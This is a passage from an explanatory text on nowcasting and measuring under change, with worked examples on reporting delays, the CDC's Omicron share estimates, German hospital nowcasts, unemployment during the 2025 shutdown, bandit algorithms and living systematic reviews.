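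1. Monday and Tuesday are complete. Together they had 512 cases after two days and 640 in the end, so a two-day-old count needs multiplying by 640 / 512 = 1.25.
2. Monday to Wednesday had 500 cases after one day and 800 after two, a factor of 1.6.
3. Monday to Thursday had 280 cases on the same day and 700 a day later, a factor of 2.5.

Thursday's count of 200 still needs two correction factors, so its nowcast is 200 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 400. About half of a day's cases are usually reported by the next evening. Friday's count of 90 needs all three factors, which multiply to 5, so its nowcast is 450. The corrected counts rise from each day to the next.

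The latest days are the most uncertain because the ministry has to infer most of their cases. Even if it knew the usual shares exactly, chance alone would give a standard error of about 9 cases for Wednesday, 20 for Thursday and 42 for Friday. Using the wrong share causes larger errors. If only 15% of Friday's cases arrived the same day instead of 20%, the true number is 600, and if 25% did, it is 360. The same five-point error for Thursday gives a range of only 364 to 444. Many statisticians narrow the range by assuming that the true curve moves smoothly, which lets them also use the rise from Monday to Thursday to estimate Friday's cases, but this helps only until the trend changes direction.

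### The reproduction number

Officials often judge an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Analysts estimate R by dividing today's new cases by the earlier cases that could have caused them. Suppose people fall ill exactly four days after the person who infected them. Monday's 300 patients then infected Friday's corrected count of 450, so R is 450 / 300 = 1.5. Using Friday's uncorrected count would give 90 / 300 = 0.3, and the ministry would think the outbreak was nearly over.

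In reality the gap varies, so analysts use a weighted average of earlier days:

R = Iₜ / Σₛ wₛ Iₜ₋ₛ,

where Iₜ is the number of new cases on day t and wₛ is the share of onward cases that appear s days after the case that caused them. They also average the result over several days to smooth out noise.

A constant undercount does not affect R, because it lowers the top and bottom of the fraction by the same proportion. But if testing changes so that the ministry finds 20% of cases on Monday and 30% on Friday, R will seem to be 1.5 in an outbreak that isn't growing.

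Estimates of R also lag behind events. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) uses a median of 5.1 days from Covid-19 infection to symptoms and, for Tokyo, a further 5.6 days or so from symptoms to report. A typical infection there therefore takes 11 or 12 days to reach the records. Nowcasting can correct for much of the reporting delay, because the first reports about a group of patients help predict how many more will follow. It cannot correct for the incubation period, because people infected yesterday have no symptoms and have left no record. Even with nowcasting, a government that imposes restrictions today will learn little about their effect from case counts for more than a week.

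Modellers in New Zealand gave officials the probability that cases were growing, which is easier to use than R. They sent the health ministry 15 reports during the 2025 winter season, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). These reports still relied on old data. The 1 August report used Covid-19 figures up to 27 July and influenza figures up to 19 July.

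### Hospital patients in Germany

In November 2021 Germany tied its Covid-19 restrictions to the number of hospital patients per 100,000 people, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9. The national public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, counted patients by the date health authorities registered their positive test. Many went to hospital days or weeks later, so the figure for each date kept rising.

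Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, found that the first published hospitalization figure included 50–60% of the patients who eventually counted, and that about 15% were still missing after two weeks. The government applied its thresholds to the first figure without correction. That figure included more than 75% of patients in Bremen but fewer than half in Saxony. A published value of 3 patients per 100,000 therefore meant a final value below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony, enough to cross the second threshold.

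Eight teams produced nowcasts every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, and Wolffram and colleagues had registered their evaluation method in advance. Their score penalised estimates far from the final figure and overly wide ranges. Most methods cut the error of the uncorrected figures by about 80%. The best single method nationally, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, cut it by about 90%. It used confirmed cases as well as hospital reports, and allowed for delays of up to 84 days, about twice the limit used by most other methods.

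The average of all the nowcasts was the most accurate for the latest four days, which matter most for decisions. It was also the most consistently available, because almost every team had technical failures on some days. But averaging could not remove an error that most teams shared. They assumed no reports would arrive after about 40 days, so their estimates, and the average, were slightly too low.

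A simple multiplication method from Karlsruhe, much like the one in the table above, narrowly had the best overall score for individual states, where Ilmenau did not compete. It did well because its ranges were realistic, though its central estimates were not especially accurate. Most of the other teams' 95% ranges missed the final figure far more than 5% of the time. Karlsruhe and Ilmenau both based their ranges on the errors in their own past nowcasts. Any agency can do this if it saves each day's estimate and compares it with the final count.

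### When the delay itself changes

All of these methods assume that something stays constant, usually the pace at which reports arrive. In mid-November 2021, Saxony's hospitals were overwhelmed with patients, and early reporting suddenly fell. Most models then gave estimates that were too low. Wolffram and colleagues knew what was happening and put a warning on their website.

Suppose that, in the invented table, cases jump to 600 on Friday, and exhausted staff report only 10% of them the same day. The ministry multiplies 60 by the usual 5 and gets 300, so the outbreak seems to have shrunk by a quarter since Thursday. Nowcasting characteristically fails in this way because a crisis slows reporting, which makes the crisis look smaller.

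Public holidays slow reporting too. After Easter 2022 the German nowcasts were considerably too low, and one team's range for Lower Saxony became so wide that it distorted the average of the teams' estimates. The median was unaffected, which is a reason to prefer it when one method might fail.

Ilmenau's method depended less on the pace of hospital reporting, but it relied on a constant share of confirmed cases going to hospital. That share fell when the milder Omicron variant arrived, so the method's estimates for January 2022 were too high. An agency is safer with two methods that would fail for different reasons, because a sudden gap between their estimates is a sign that one may be wrong.

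Violence can also delay reports. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), a study of a database of political violence in Africa, found that the delay depended on how severe the fighting was and where it took place, and that these effects differed by country. Software can account for such patterns. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes a way for machine-learning models to use details of each event to estimate both how many events happen and how long they take to be reported. But a model trained on past delays has no basis for predicting a new kind of disruption.

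The ministry can often detect a change in the reporting delay within a day. Friday's count should grow to about 2.5 times its size by Saturday evening. If it grows fourfold, reports are probably arriving more slowly than usual and Friday's nowcast was too low. The ministry could also measure the delay soon enough to be useful by phoning a dozen hospitals on Friday and asking how many patients they have not yet reported.

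### Omicron's share of US cases in December 2021

CDC tracks SARS-CoV-2 variants by sequencing virus samples. Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues report in *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* that turning a sample into a usable sequence took a median of 15 days in the second half of 2021. CDC therefore estimated the latest two weeks by projecting each variant's earlier growth forward, but these estimates fluctuated widely when Omicron arrived.

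| Week ending | First estimate | Estimate a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December | about 3% | about 13% |
| 18 December | 73% | 23% |
| 25 December | 59% | 77% |

CDC's *COVID Data Tracker Weekly Review* (2021) gave the first estimate of Omicron's share of US COVID cases, and OPB's *Omicron sweeps across nation, now 73% of new US COVID cases* (2021) reported its revision. WHYY's *The CDC slashes estimates of omicron's prevalence in the U.S* reported that CDC had cut its estimate from 73% to 23%, and Global News reported the rise to 77%. Lambrou and colleagues confirm that the 73% was wrong. In CDC's later record, Omicron first exceeded half of infections in the week ending 25 December.

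The virologist David O'Connor told reporters that CDC's 73% estimate of Omicron's prevalence got far more attention than its margin of error, according to Medical Xpress' *CDC lowers estimate of Omicron's prevalence in U.S* (2021). That is fair, but the revised figure also fell below CDC's 95% range, which was 34% to 94.9% according to a reporter's post that Twitchy (2021) reproduced. The following week's range was 41.5% to 74%, and the revised figure for that week was above it.

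Projecting fast growth over two weeks magnifies small errors. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of cases. If its odds double every 3.2 days, as CDC later estimated for Omicron, its share after two weeks is 17%. If they double every two days, it is 56%. With only a handful of early sequences, CDC could not confidently tell these two growth rates apart.

The early sequences may also have been unrepresentative. A common Covid-19 test failed to detect one of Omicron's genes, so laboratories could spot likely cases and sequence them first. Popular Science's *Why it's so hard to make quick, accurate estimates on new COVID* gives this as one reason for the swing. If this selection made the starting share look like 2% instead of 1%, the projection at the slower growth rate would be 30% instead of 17%. CDC adjusted for the oversampling it knew about, but Lambrou and colleagues still list oversampling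 as a possible source of bias.

A quick calculation could have raised doubts at the time. For Omicron's share to go from 3% to 73% in a week, its odds would have to double every 26 hours. Starting from the revised 13%, they would have to double every 40 hours, whereas Delta's had doubled about once a week. *What's up with the CDC nowcast*, a post on the forum LessWrong that week, asked whether the jump was plausible.

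The error mattered for treatment because an antibody drug that worked only against Delta would have helped about 27% of patients if the first figure was right, and 77% if the second was. A hospital that believed the first could have stopped using a drug that would still have helped most of its patients.

CDC says on its later *Variant Proportions* page that its nowcasts consistently match the sequencing data that arrive two to three weeks afterwards. It also warns that the nowcasts are less certain for a fast-growing new variant and may be biased around holidays, and both conditions were present in December 2021.

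More elaborate models may not solve the problem of late and incomplete data. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a simple baseline that pooled sequences from the whole country. Over the 2024–25 season, most of the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse. Models built for a single place did better than those covering every state, perhaps because their builders had more local data and got it sooner. This suggests spending money on faster sequencing before more elaborate models, though MacArthur and colleagues say much remains to be learned about how the models perform when a new variant emerges.

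### US unemployment during the 2025 shutdown

On 1 October 2025 the US government shut down, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing job figures. Eight days earlier, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had launched a twice-monthly estimate of the unemployment rate (Chicago Fed, 2025). The Chicago Fed combines official survey data with benefit claims, Google searches, online job advertisements and other sources to estimate how fast people are losing and finding jobs, then calculates the unemployment rate from those estimates.

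| Month | Chicago Fed estimate | Official rate, published later |
|---|---|---|
| September | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| October | 4.36%, later raised to 4.46% | None |
| November | 4.44% | 4.6% |

The Chicago Fed published its estimate of the September unemployment rate on 2 October, according to Reuters' *US unemployment rate likely steady at 4.3% in September, Chicago Fed says* (2025). Kitco's *US unemployment rate rounds up to 4.4% in October, Chicago Fed estimates* (2025) gives the bank's first estimate for October. investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025) gives the revised October figure and the November estimate, which was published on 4 December, twelve days before the official November rate. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Employment and the Unemployment Rate Rose in November* (2025) notes that the government did not survey households in October, so that month's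 estimate can never be checked against an official rate.

The Chicago Fed's estimates were close to the official unemployment rate but missed its rise. They showed unemployment falling slightly between October and November, while the official rate rose by 0.2 points between September and November. Using September's 4.4% as the estimate for November would have given an error of 0.2 points, compared with 0.16 for the Chicago Fed. Two months are too few to judge the method, though, and BLS described November's rate as little changed from September's.

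The model normally starts from the latest official rate and estimates the change since then. During the shutdown it had to start from its own previous estimate, so one month's error could carry over into the next. MNI's *Chicago Fed Suggests Small Unemployment Uptick In October* reported that the uncertainty was larger than usual and would keep growing. A nowcast can fill a gap in official data for a month or two, but it depends on the survey it replaces. The Chicago Fed had described its estimate as an early indication, not a substitute.

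### Cases that never reach the records

Nowcasting corrects for late reports but not for missing ones. *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the true number of Ebola infections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo might be three times the recorded total, which was then more than 5,000. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) says that 307 of the 482 deaths reported in one October update happened in communities rather than in treatment centres, a sign that health workers were finding many patients late. Some patients who die at home probably never enter the records.

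If the records miss two-thirds of patients throughout the outbreak, growth rates and R are still about right, but the ministry needs three times as many beds as the official count implies. If the missing share rises because tracing teams can't keep up, the outbreak seems to be slowing when it isn't. Correcting for delay would not reveal either problem. Testing a random sample of people who die at home would help show what share of Ebola deaths the records miss.

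### What a nowcast is worth

A nowcast is available sooner than complete data but has more error. In the earlier example of a government facing a new virus, restrictions cost 100 and, if the threat is real, prevent losses of 600 if imposed today or 300 if imposed in a week. When the chance of a real threat is 25%, restricting at once and waiting a week for complete data each have an expected value of 50.

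Now suppose a nowcast is available today and is right with probability q, whether or not the threat is real. If the government restricts only when the nowcast indicates a real threat, it expects

0.25 × q × 500 − 0.75 × (1 − q) × 100 = 200q − 75.

An 80% accurate nowcast is worth 85, while waiting for certainty is worth 50. If the government acts on the nowcast but waits for the complete data whenever the nowcast is reassuring, it catches some of the threats that the nowcast missed, which raises the value to 95.

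The accuracy that a nowcast needs depends on how much a week's delay costs.

| Losses that restrictions can still prevent after a week | Value of waiting for complete data | Accuracy at which acting on the nowcast is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 450 | 87.5 | 81% |
| 580 | 120 | 97.5% |

In a fast outbreak, a nowcast that is wrong more than a third of the time can be as useful as a perfect answer next week. If little is lost by waiting, the nowcast has to be almost perfect to be as useful as the later answer.

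Even when waiting does no harm, complete data describe the past, so a decision maker may have to choose between an exact old figure and a rough current one. Suppose a quantity returns to its average, with a standard deviation of σ and a half-life of h weeks. An estimate of today's value (a nowcast) is then more useful than an exact figure from k weeks ago if its error is smaller than σ × √(2^(2k/h) − 1). For two-week-old data, the nowcast's error can be as large as 1.7 times σ if the half-life is two weeks, but must be below a third of σ if the half-life is six months. Old data can still be worth including, as *EpiFlow* (2026) found when it simulated delays of one and two weeks in measurements of virus in wastewater and the measurements still improved disease forecasts.

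These calculations apply only if the government knows how accurate its nowcast is. If slower reporting has cut the accuracy from 80% to 50% and the government still trusts the nowcast, acting on it is worth 25, half of what the government would get by ignoring it. If this happens one time in five, a check that reveals the drop in accuracy is worth 5 on average, a twentieth of the cost of the restrictions. A few phone calls to hospitals could serve as the check and would cost much less than that.

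## Measuring again and again when the answer keeps moving

When a quantity keeps changing, the ministry has to keep measuring it. It must decide how often to measure and how many of its old readings to include in the estimate.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose the ministry tests a random sample of people every week to estimate how many in every 10,000 are infected. Each survey has a standard error of 10, and the true figure takes a random step up or down each week. Averaging several surveys reduces the sampling error, but it also includes readings from weeks when the true figure was different.

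If s is the standard error of one survey and the ministry averages the last n surveys, sampling adds s²/n to the expected squared error. Drift adds about qn/3, where q is the average squared weekly change in the true value. The factor of 1/3 arises because each change distorts the average only through the surveys taken before it. That share is nearly all of the surveys for the newest change and hardly any for the oldest, and the squares of the shares average about a third.

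The sum s²/n + qn/3 is smallest when its two parts are equal, which happens at

n = s × √(3/q).

With s = 10, the best window is about 17 weeks if the typical step is 1 (q = 1) and about 6 weeks if it is 3 (q = 9).

| Surveys averaged | Typical error if the weekly step is 1 | Typical error if the weekly step is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 17 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 12.1 |

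With the larger steps, a 50-week average is less accurate than the latest survey alone. But a window half or twice the best length raises the typical error by only about 12%, so a rough estimate of the weekly step is enough to choose the window.

The ministry can get that estimate from its own records. The squared difference between two surveys k weeks apart averages 2s² + kq. If it averages 209 for surveys one week apart and 290 for surveys ten weeks apart, q is (290 − 209) / 9 = 9 and s² is 100. The method needs a long run of surveys because single differences are noisy.

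A window gives each survey full weight until it drops out. Weights that fade with age do slightly better. In the case with larger steps, the best rule gives each new survey a weight of 26% and the previous estimate 74%, and its typical error is 5.1, compared with 5.5 for the window. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, point out that Bayes' rule produces this kind of forgetting automatically. When a quantity tends to return to an average, the weight on old readings shrinks by a constant factor each period, and the estimate moves back towards the average when there are few recent readings.

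Neither method suits a sudden switch, after which every earlier reading is misleading. In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi studied a seller who sets prices in a changing market without knowing how customers will respond. They recommend windows or fading weights for gradual change, and repeated tests for a break when change is sudden. They found that gradual change is worse for the seller, even though sudden change can make all the accumulated data worthless, because gradual change can be practically undetectable while the losses from it add up.

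### How often to measure

If a survey has no fixed cost, small frequent surveys are better than large rare ones. Suppose the weekly step is 3 and the ministry combines its surveys with the best weights. Weekly surveys then give an average squared error of 25.8, compared with 30.5 for one survey every four weeks with four times the sample.

The size of each survey depends on how persistent the quantity is. In Davies's 2026 model, an agency tracks a quantity that returns to its average. The agency's loss each period is the squared error of its estimate, and it can buy a measurement of any precision (one divided by the measurement's squared error) at a fixed price per unit. The best policy is to aim for a target squared error, V*. P is the squared error the agency expects before it measures.

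1. If P is above V*, the agency buys a precision of 1/V* − 1/P, which brings the error down to exactly V*.
2. If P is at or below V*, it buys nothing.

The target solves

1/V² − δρ²/(ρ²V + σ²)² = 1/c,

where ρ is the persistence, σ² the variance of the shock in each period, c the price of precision and δ the discount factor, which is how much the agency values the next period relative to this one. The term with δ reflects the fact that a measurement bought today still helps tomorrow. Without it, the target would be √c whatever the persistence.

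With a shock variance of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a price of 3, the rule gives these results.

| Persistence | Half-life in periods | Squared error before measuring | Squared error after | Precision bought | Total cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | none | 1.33 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 0.03 | 1.55 |
| 0.84 | 4.0 | 2.01 | 1.43 | 0.20 | 2.03 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 2.29 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 2.22 |

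At a persistence of 0.5, a measurement goes out of date too quickly to be worth its price. As persistence rises, each measurement stays useful for longer and the agency buys more precision. If precision is proportional to sample size, the agency needs to sample more than six times as many people at a persistence of 0.84 as at 0.6.

The opposing effects of persistence mentioned earlier also move the target, which falls until persistence reaches about 0.84 and then rises again. In this example the target changes far less than the amount of measurement does, staying between 1.427 and 1.454 as persistence goes from 0.6 to 0.95.

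Davies also proves that greater persistence always raises the total cost if the size of the shocks is held fixed. Under that condition, a more persistent quantity also varies more widely around its average. If the shocks shrink enough to keep the long-run spread the same as at a persistence of 0.84, the cost at 0.95 is about 1.57, well below 2.03. A ministry comparing two quantities that vary over a similar range should therefore expect a lower total cost for following the more persistent one.

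Considering only the current period also raises an agency's total cost. At a persistence of 0.84, such an agency chooses a measurement precision of 0.13 instead of 0.20, which saves money on measurement but brings its total cost to 2.11 per period.

### Fixed costs and regular updates

Most surveys have fixed costs, such as training staff, obtaining approvals and drawing the sample. Barilla shows that when measuring has a fixed cost and the world switches between two states, the best policy is eventually either to stop measuring or to measure at regular intervals, each time restoring the same level of confidence.

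Suppose that at any time one of two treatments is better, that each is better half the time in the long run, and that choosing the better one saves 20 more lives a month than choosing the other. A survey reveals which is better but uses resources that would have saved 10 lives. Just after a survey, the ministry saves 10 more lives a month than it would by guessing, and this gain halves with every half-life that passes.

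| Half-life of the finding | Best interval between surveys | Net lives saved per month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9.1 months | 7.7 |
| 6 months | 5.0 months | 5.6 |
| 3 months | 3.9 months | 4.0 |
| 1.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.1 |
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 0.9 |
| 0.75 months | 4.6 months | 0.1 |
| Under 0.69 months | never survey | 0 |

As the world changes faster, the best frequency of surveys rises, then falls, and finally reaches zero. When the half-life is under three weeks, a survey saves fewer than 10 lives even if the ministry uses it until it has no value left. Barilla proves that the same pattern holds at very slow and very fast rates of change whenever the two states are symmetrical, though between these extremes the best frequency can rise and fall more than once.

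He also describes "learning traps", in which someone who starts with poor information may rightly never begin to measure, while someone with good information, under the same conditions and prices, rightly keeps measuring forever. This happens because going from ignorance to confidence costs more than restoring confidence that has slipped a little. A ministry that lets a working surveillance system lapse to save money may therefore find that restarting it isn't worthwhile, even though continuing it would have been. The ministry should weigh the saving against that loss.

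As the fixed cost approaches zero, the best policy shifts from surveying to watching continuously for one rare kind of news. The decision maker keeps the current belief until that news comes, then changes it at once.

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, found a similar divide for a monopolist whose demand curve changes at random. In one regime the firm experiments heavily with its prices and tracks demand well. In the other it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually uses only part of its possible price range. The best policy jumps between these regimes when the rate of change or the firm's patience passes a threshold. Two agencies with nearly identical problems can therefore be right to act very differently, and halving a well-designed tracking programme may not be a sensible compromise.

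### Learning from one's own choices

A survey gives the ministry the same information whatever it decides, but a clinic that gives all its patients one drug learns nothing about the other. This is the bandit problem mentioned earlier, and the clinic must sometimes use the drug that looks worse to find out whether it still is worse.

One common method adds a bonus to each option's average result, with larger bonuses for options the clinic has tried less often. The clinic then picks the option with the highest total. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* adapts this method to a changing world in two ways. One version calculates the averages and bonuses from only the most recent rounds, and the other gives older results less weight. In both, the results for a neglected option drop out or count for less, so its bonus grows until the clinic tries it again.

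If the clinic did not forget old results, it would almost stop testing the drug that is doing worse. That works well in a fixed world, where losses would then grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any method this efficient in a fixed world can lose nearly as much as possible when the best option changes, because it hardly ever checks the alternatives. To notice a change, the clinic has to keep doing some testing that looks wasteful.

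Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how high that price must be. They compare a method with an imaginary chooser who always knows which option is best at the moment, and call the shortfall regret. They limit how much the world can change by a "variation budget", V. To calculate it, take the largest change in any option's average payoff from each round to the next, and add these changes up. For K options and T rounds, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is proportional to

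(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

A rough argument gives the same formula. Suppose the clinic discards its data and starts again every B rounds. In each block, it loses about √(KB) while learning which of K options is best, which adds up to about T × √(K/B) over T/B blocks. Change within the blocks adds a loss of up to about B × V. The clinic wastes effort on relearning if the blocks are short and relies on stale results if they are long. The total loss is smallest when B is proportional to K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), which gives the formula.

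They prove that no method can do better by considering a case where time is divided into blocks and, in each block, one option picked at random is slightly better than the rest. Its advantage is about as small as the error left after a whole block of testing, so no method can reliably find it before the block ends. Results from one block don't help in the next.

The formula implies that eight times as much change only doubles the loss. With a fixed budget of change, ten times as many rounds cut the average loss per round by about half, compared with two-thirds in a world that doesn't change. If the world keeps changing at a steady pace, the total change V grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and the loss per round never shrinks. A health service in that position should treat testing as a permanent expense instead of a project with an end date.

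These results describe the worst case and leave out constants, so a ministry cannot use them to estimate how many lives are at stake. They are more useful for identifying effort that would be wasted. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic restarts, sliding windows and discounting all achieve the best possible rate. The choice among them matters less than forgetting old data at about the right speed, and for that the clinic needs a rough idea of V. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi left open whether a method could do as well when V is unknown. They suggested running several guesses of V side by side and switching among them according to results. Min and Russo cite later methods that adapt to an unknown number of switches.

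### Information that expires before use

Forgetting old data improves the clinic's estimates but doesn't determine which tests are worth running. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and before each round there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with a new coin chosen the same way.

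One toss reveals everything about the second coin, but that coin has almost certainly gone by the next round. The best policy is to toss only the first coin and earn 99 cents a round. Thompson sampling, the standard method described earlier, chooses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents a round. Versions with sliding windows, discounting or change detection don't fix the problem because they still toss the second coin some of the time.

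Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling instead. In each round, the method follows three steps:

1. Draw one plausible sequence of future payoffs for every option, given the results so far.
2. Work out what each option would be expected to pay now if that future were known.
3. Pick the option with the highest expected payoff.

If a coin is never replaced, knowing its future would reveal a great deal about its present, so the estimates in the second step vary widely and the method explores. Knowing the future of the fast-changing coin would reveal almost nothing about its present, so its estimate stays near 50 cents and the method keeps choosing the first coin.

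Testing the second coin costs 49 cents on average, and a coin that lands heads earns only a cent a round more than the first. So in a long game, the test is worthwhile only if coins last more than about 100 rounds on average. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, predictive sampling did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment they tried. But it needs a model of how quickly each option changes, and a ministry that overestimates the change will stop testing options too soon.

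### How often the best option changes

An option's payoff can change constantly without affecting which option is best, so a ranking of options can stay accurate longer than an estimate of effect size. Min and Russo simulate two options whose payoffs share large, rapid swings and also have slower swings of their own. The payoffs are extremely volatile over 1,000 rounds, but the best option changes only five times. The learning methods' performance depends heavily on the speed of the separate swings and hardly at all on the speed of the shared ones.

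Their other example is a news website that recommends one of 25 articles and regularly replaces old ones. If each article lasts for 1,000 visits on average, the site replaces one about every 40 visits, but the best article changes only about every 540 visits. A site that restarted its measurements after every replacement would throw away most of what it knew.

Min and Russo show that the average loss per round is at most roughly proportional to

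σ × √(K/τ),

where σ is now the noise in a single result, K the number of options and τ the average time before the best option changes. Thompson sampling achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors, and they construct a problem in which no method can do much better. To halve the loss, the best option has to last four times as long. This fits with the failure of Thompson sampling in the coin game, because the guarantee means little when the best option changes about every second round.

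Predictable change is less of a problem. The more general result depends on how hard it is to guess which option will be best next from those that were best before. If the best option changes with the hour or the season in a known pattern, someone can follow it by the clock or calendar with little testing.

### When to stop tracking

A fixed policy is better when tracking the best option does more harm than good. Suppose a clinic has two drugs. At any time, 70% of patients recover within a week on one drug and 40% on the other, and new variants make the drugs swap places. The clinic needs results from about 40 patients on the currently worse drug to notice a swap, so it keeps giving that drug to a share of its patients. A larger share reveals the swap sooner but gives more patients the worse drug in the meantime. If swaps come every N patients, the best share is √(40/N).

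A third drug lets 58% of patients recover whatever the variant.

| Patients between swaps | Share given the drug that looks worse | Recovery rate when tracking | Recovery rate on the steady drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10% | 64.6% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 60.4% | 58% |
| 500 | 28% | 57.8% | 58% |
| 250 | 40% | 55.6% | 58% |

Tracking is worthwhile only if swaps are at least about 520 patients apart. If the clinic treats another 100 patients before the results come in, the figure rises to about 870. Faster results can therefore make tracking worthwhile again, even if the drugs stay the same. A good steady option usually relies on something the change cannot affect. Dexamethasone, for example, targets the patient's inflammation, so its effect does not depend on the shape of the virus.

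Min and Russo describe simpler targets, between full tracking and a fixed choice, that need less information. The clinic can limit itself to a few switches over the whole period, or keep its current drug until the shortfall exceeds a set margin, which avoids switches that gain little. If payoffs combine a stable part with rapid fluctuations, the clinic can look for the option with the best long-run average and treat the fluctuations as noise. A method designed to follow the fluctuations will keep exploring forever without catching them.

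The clinic can use its saved readings to work out what it would have chosen each week by tracking and by holding to the steady option, then compare the results, including the cost of the tests. For each week, it should use only the data available at the time, since later corrections would make tracking look better than it would have been.

The decision to stop testing can also go out of date. If variant swaps become rare, tracking becomes worthwhile again, but a clinic that has stopped testing won't know that this has happened. A regular sample too small to guide treatment can still show whether the rate of change has fallen.

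## Keeping a review of the evidence current

A ministry's own surveys and trials answer only some of its questions. For most of the others, it relies on systematic reviews, in which researchers follow stated rules to search for every study on a question, judge the quality of each and usually pool the results. A review can go out of date simply because new studies appear. If the world has changed, its older studies may also no longer apply.

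### How fast reviews age

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, examined 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005, looking for the first signal that each needed updating. A signal could be news of a harm, or new trials that made a main result gain or lose statistical significance or changed the size of an effect by at least half. The median review lasted 5.5 years without a signal (interval 4.6 to 7.6), but 23% had one within two years of publication. In 7%, the signal appeared before the review was published.

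Much of the early ageing happened before publication. Within a year of publication, 15% of reviews had a signal that they needed updating, compared with only 4% within a year of the last search for studies. The search date is therefore a better guide to a review's age than the publication date. Reviews about heart disease, and reviews whose trials disagreed with one another, aged more than twice as fast as others. Shojania and colleagues judged the signals without specialists in each subject, who might have dismissed some of them.

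Reviews seem to go out of date faster in fields where researchers publish heavily. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for such fields. It also reports that a search on animal models of nerve pain, repeated after three years, found 11,000 new publications to screen.

*Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports a median time to update of 35 months for 204 reviews. Of the 171 whose trials had known dates, only 60 had any new trials. Fifteen had a new trial within a year of publication, and their median time to update was still 25 months.

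According to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, only 3% to 9% of updates by Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, changed the results and conclusions. That is far below the 57% of reviews in which Shojania and colleagues eventually found a signal for updating, partly because a signal doesn't always overturn a conclusion. Updating every review on the same schedule therefore wastes work on most of them and updates a few too late.

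### How to run a living review

Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2014. A living review is a systematic review that its authors search and update continually. The procedure has six steps:

1. Check that the question qualifies. It should matter to a decision, the evidence should be uncertain, and new studies should be on the way. Trial registers show whether they are.
2. Search at a fixed interval, often monthly, and screen whatever is new.
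3. Decide in advance what will prompt a new version, which can be a date or a study likely to change the conclusion.
4. Allow for the repeated analyses.
5. Tell readers what each version changed and when the last search took place.
6. Set a rule for stopping.

The fourth step deals with repeated testing, which is also a problem for interim analyses in a trial. If reviewers apply the standard test ten times as data accumulate in equal amounts, a useless drug has a 19% chance of passing at least once. Reviewers can use the stricter significance thresholds designed for interim analyses, but they have to guess how many patients future trials will enrol, because nobody controls the total. The correction matters less to a reader who combines the estimated effect with a prior than to one who waits for the result to become significant.

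No statistical boundary corrects for the order in which trials appear. Trials with good results tend to come out sooner than disappointing ones, so the first versions of a living review often make the treatment look better than it is. Reviewers can list the registered trials that have finished but not reported, which shows readers how much may be missing.

For the fifth step, the journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* offered a simple model during the pandemic. It published a short alert when new studies left a conclusion unchanged and a major update when they changed it. Cochrane's review of the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid used a public spreadsheet to log new evidence between versions.

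A review can stop being updated because the question is settled, because no more studies are coming, because nobody uses the treatment any more, or because the money has run out. Readers need to know which, because they can rely on a settled conclusion for years but should search for newer studies themselves if the money ran out. When a team gives no notice, *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, the protocol for a survey of such reviews, treats the review as no longer living once the team has published nothing for three times its planned interval.

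### How many are still alive

Cochrane and a partner network tried the method before the pandemic. For *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (2019), Millard, Synnot and colleagues interviewed 27 people who worked on six pilot reviews. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* reports that teams screened between 3 and 300 records a month, and that authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on the work. Participants were enthusiastic but already worried about publishing delays and long-term funding.

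*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 living reviews that Cochrane published on Covid-19. As of June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once and only four more than once, yet 20 still carried the "living" label. Six were supposed to be updated every four to six months, but only one kept to that schedule.

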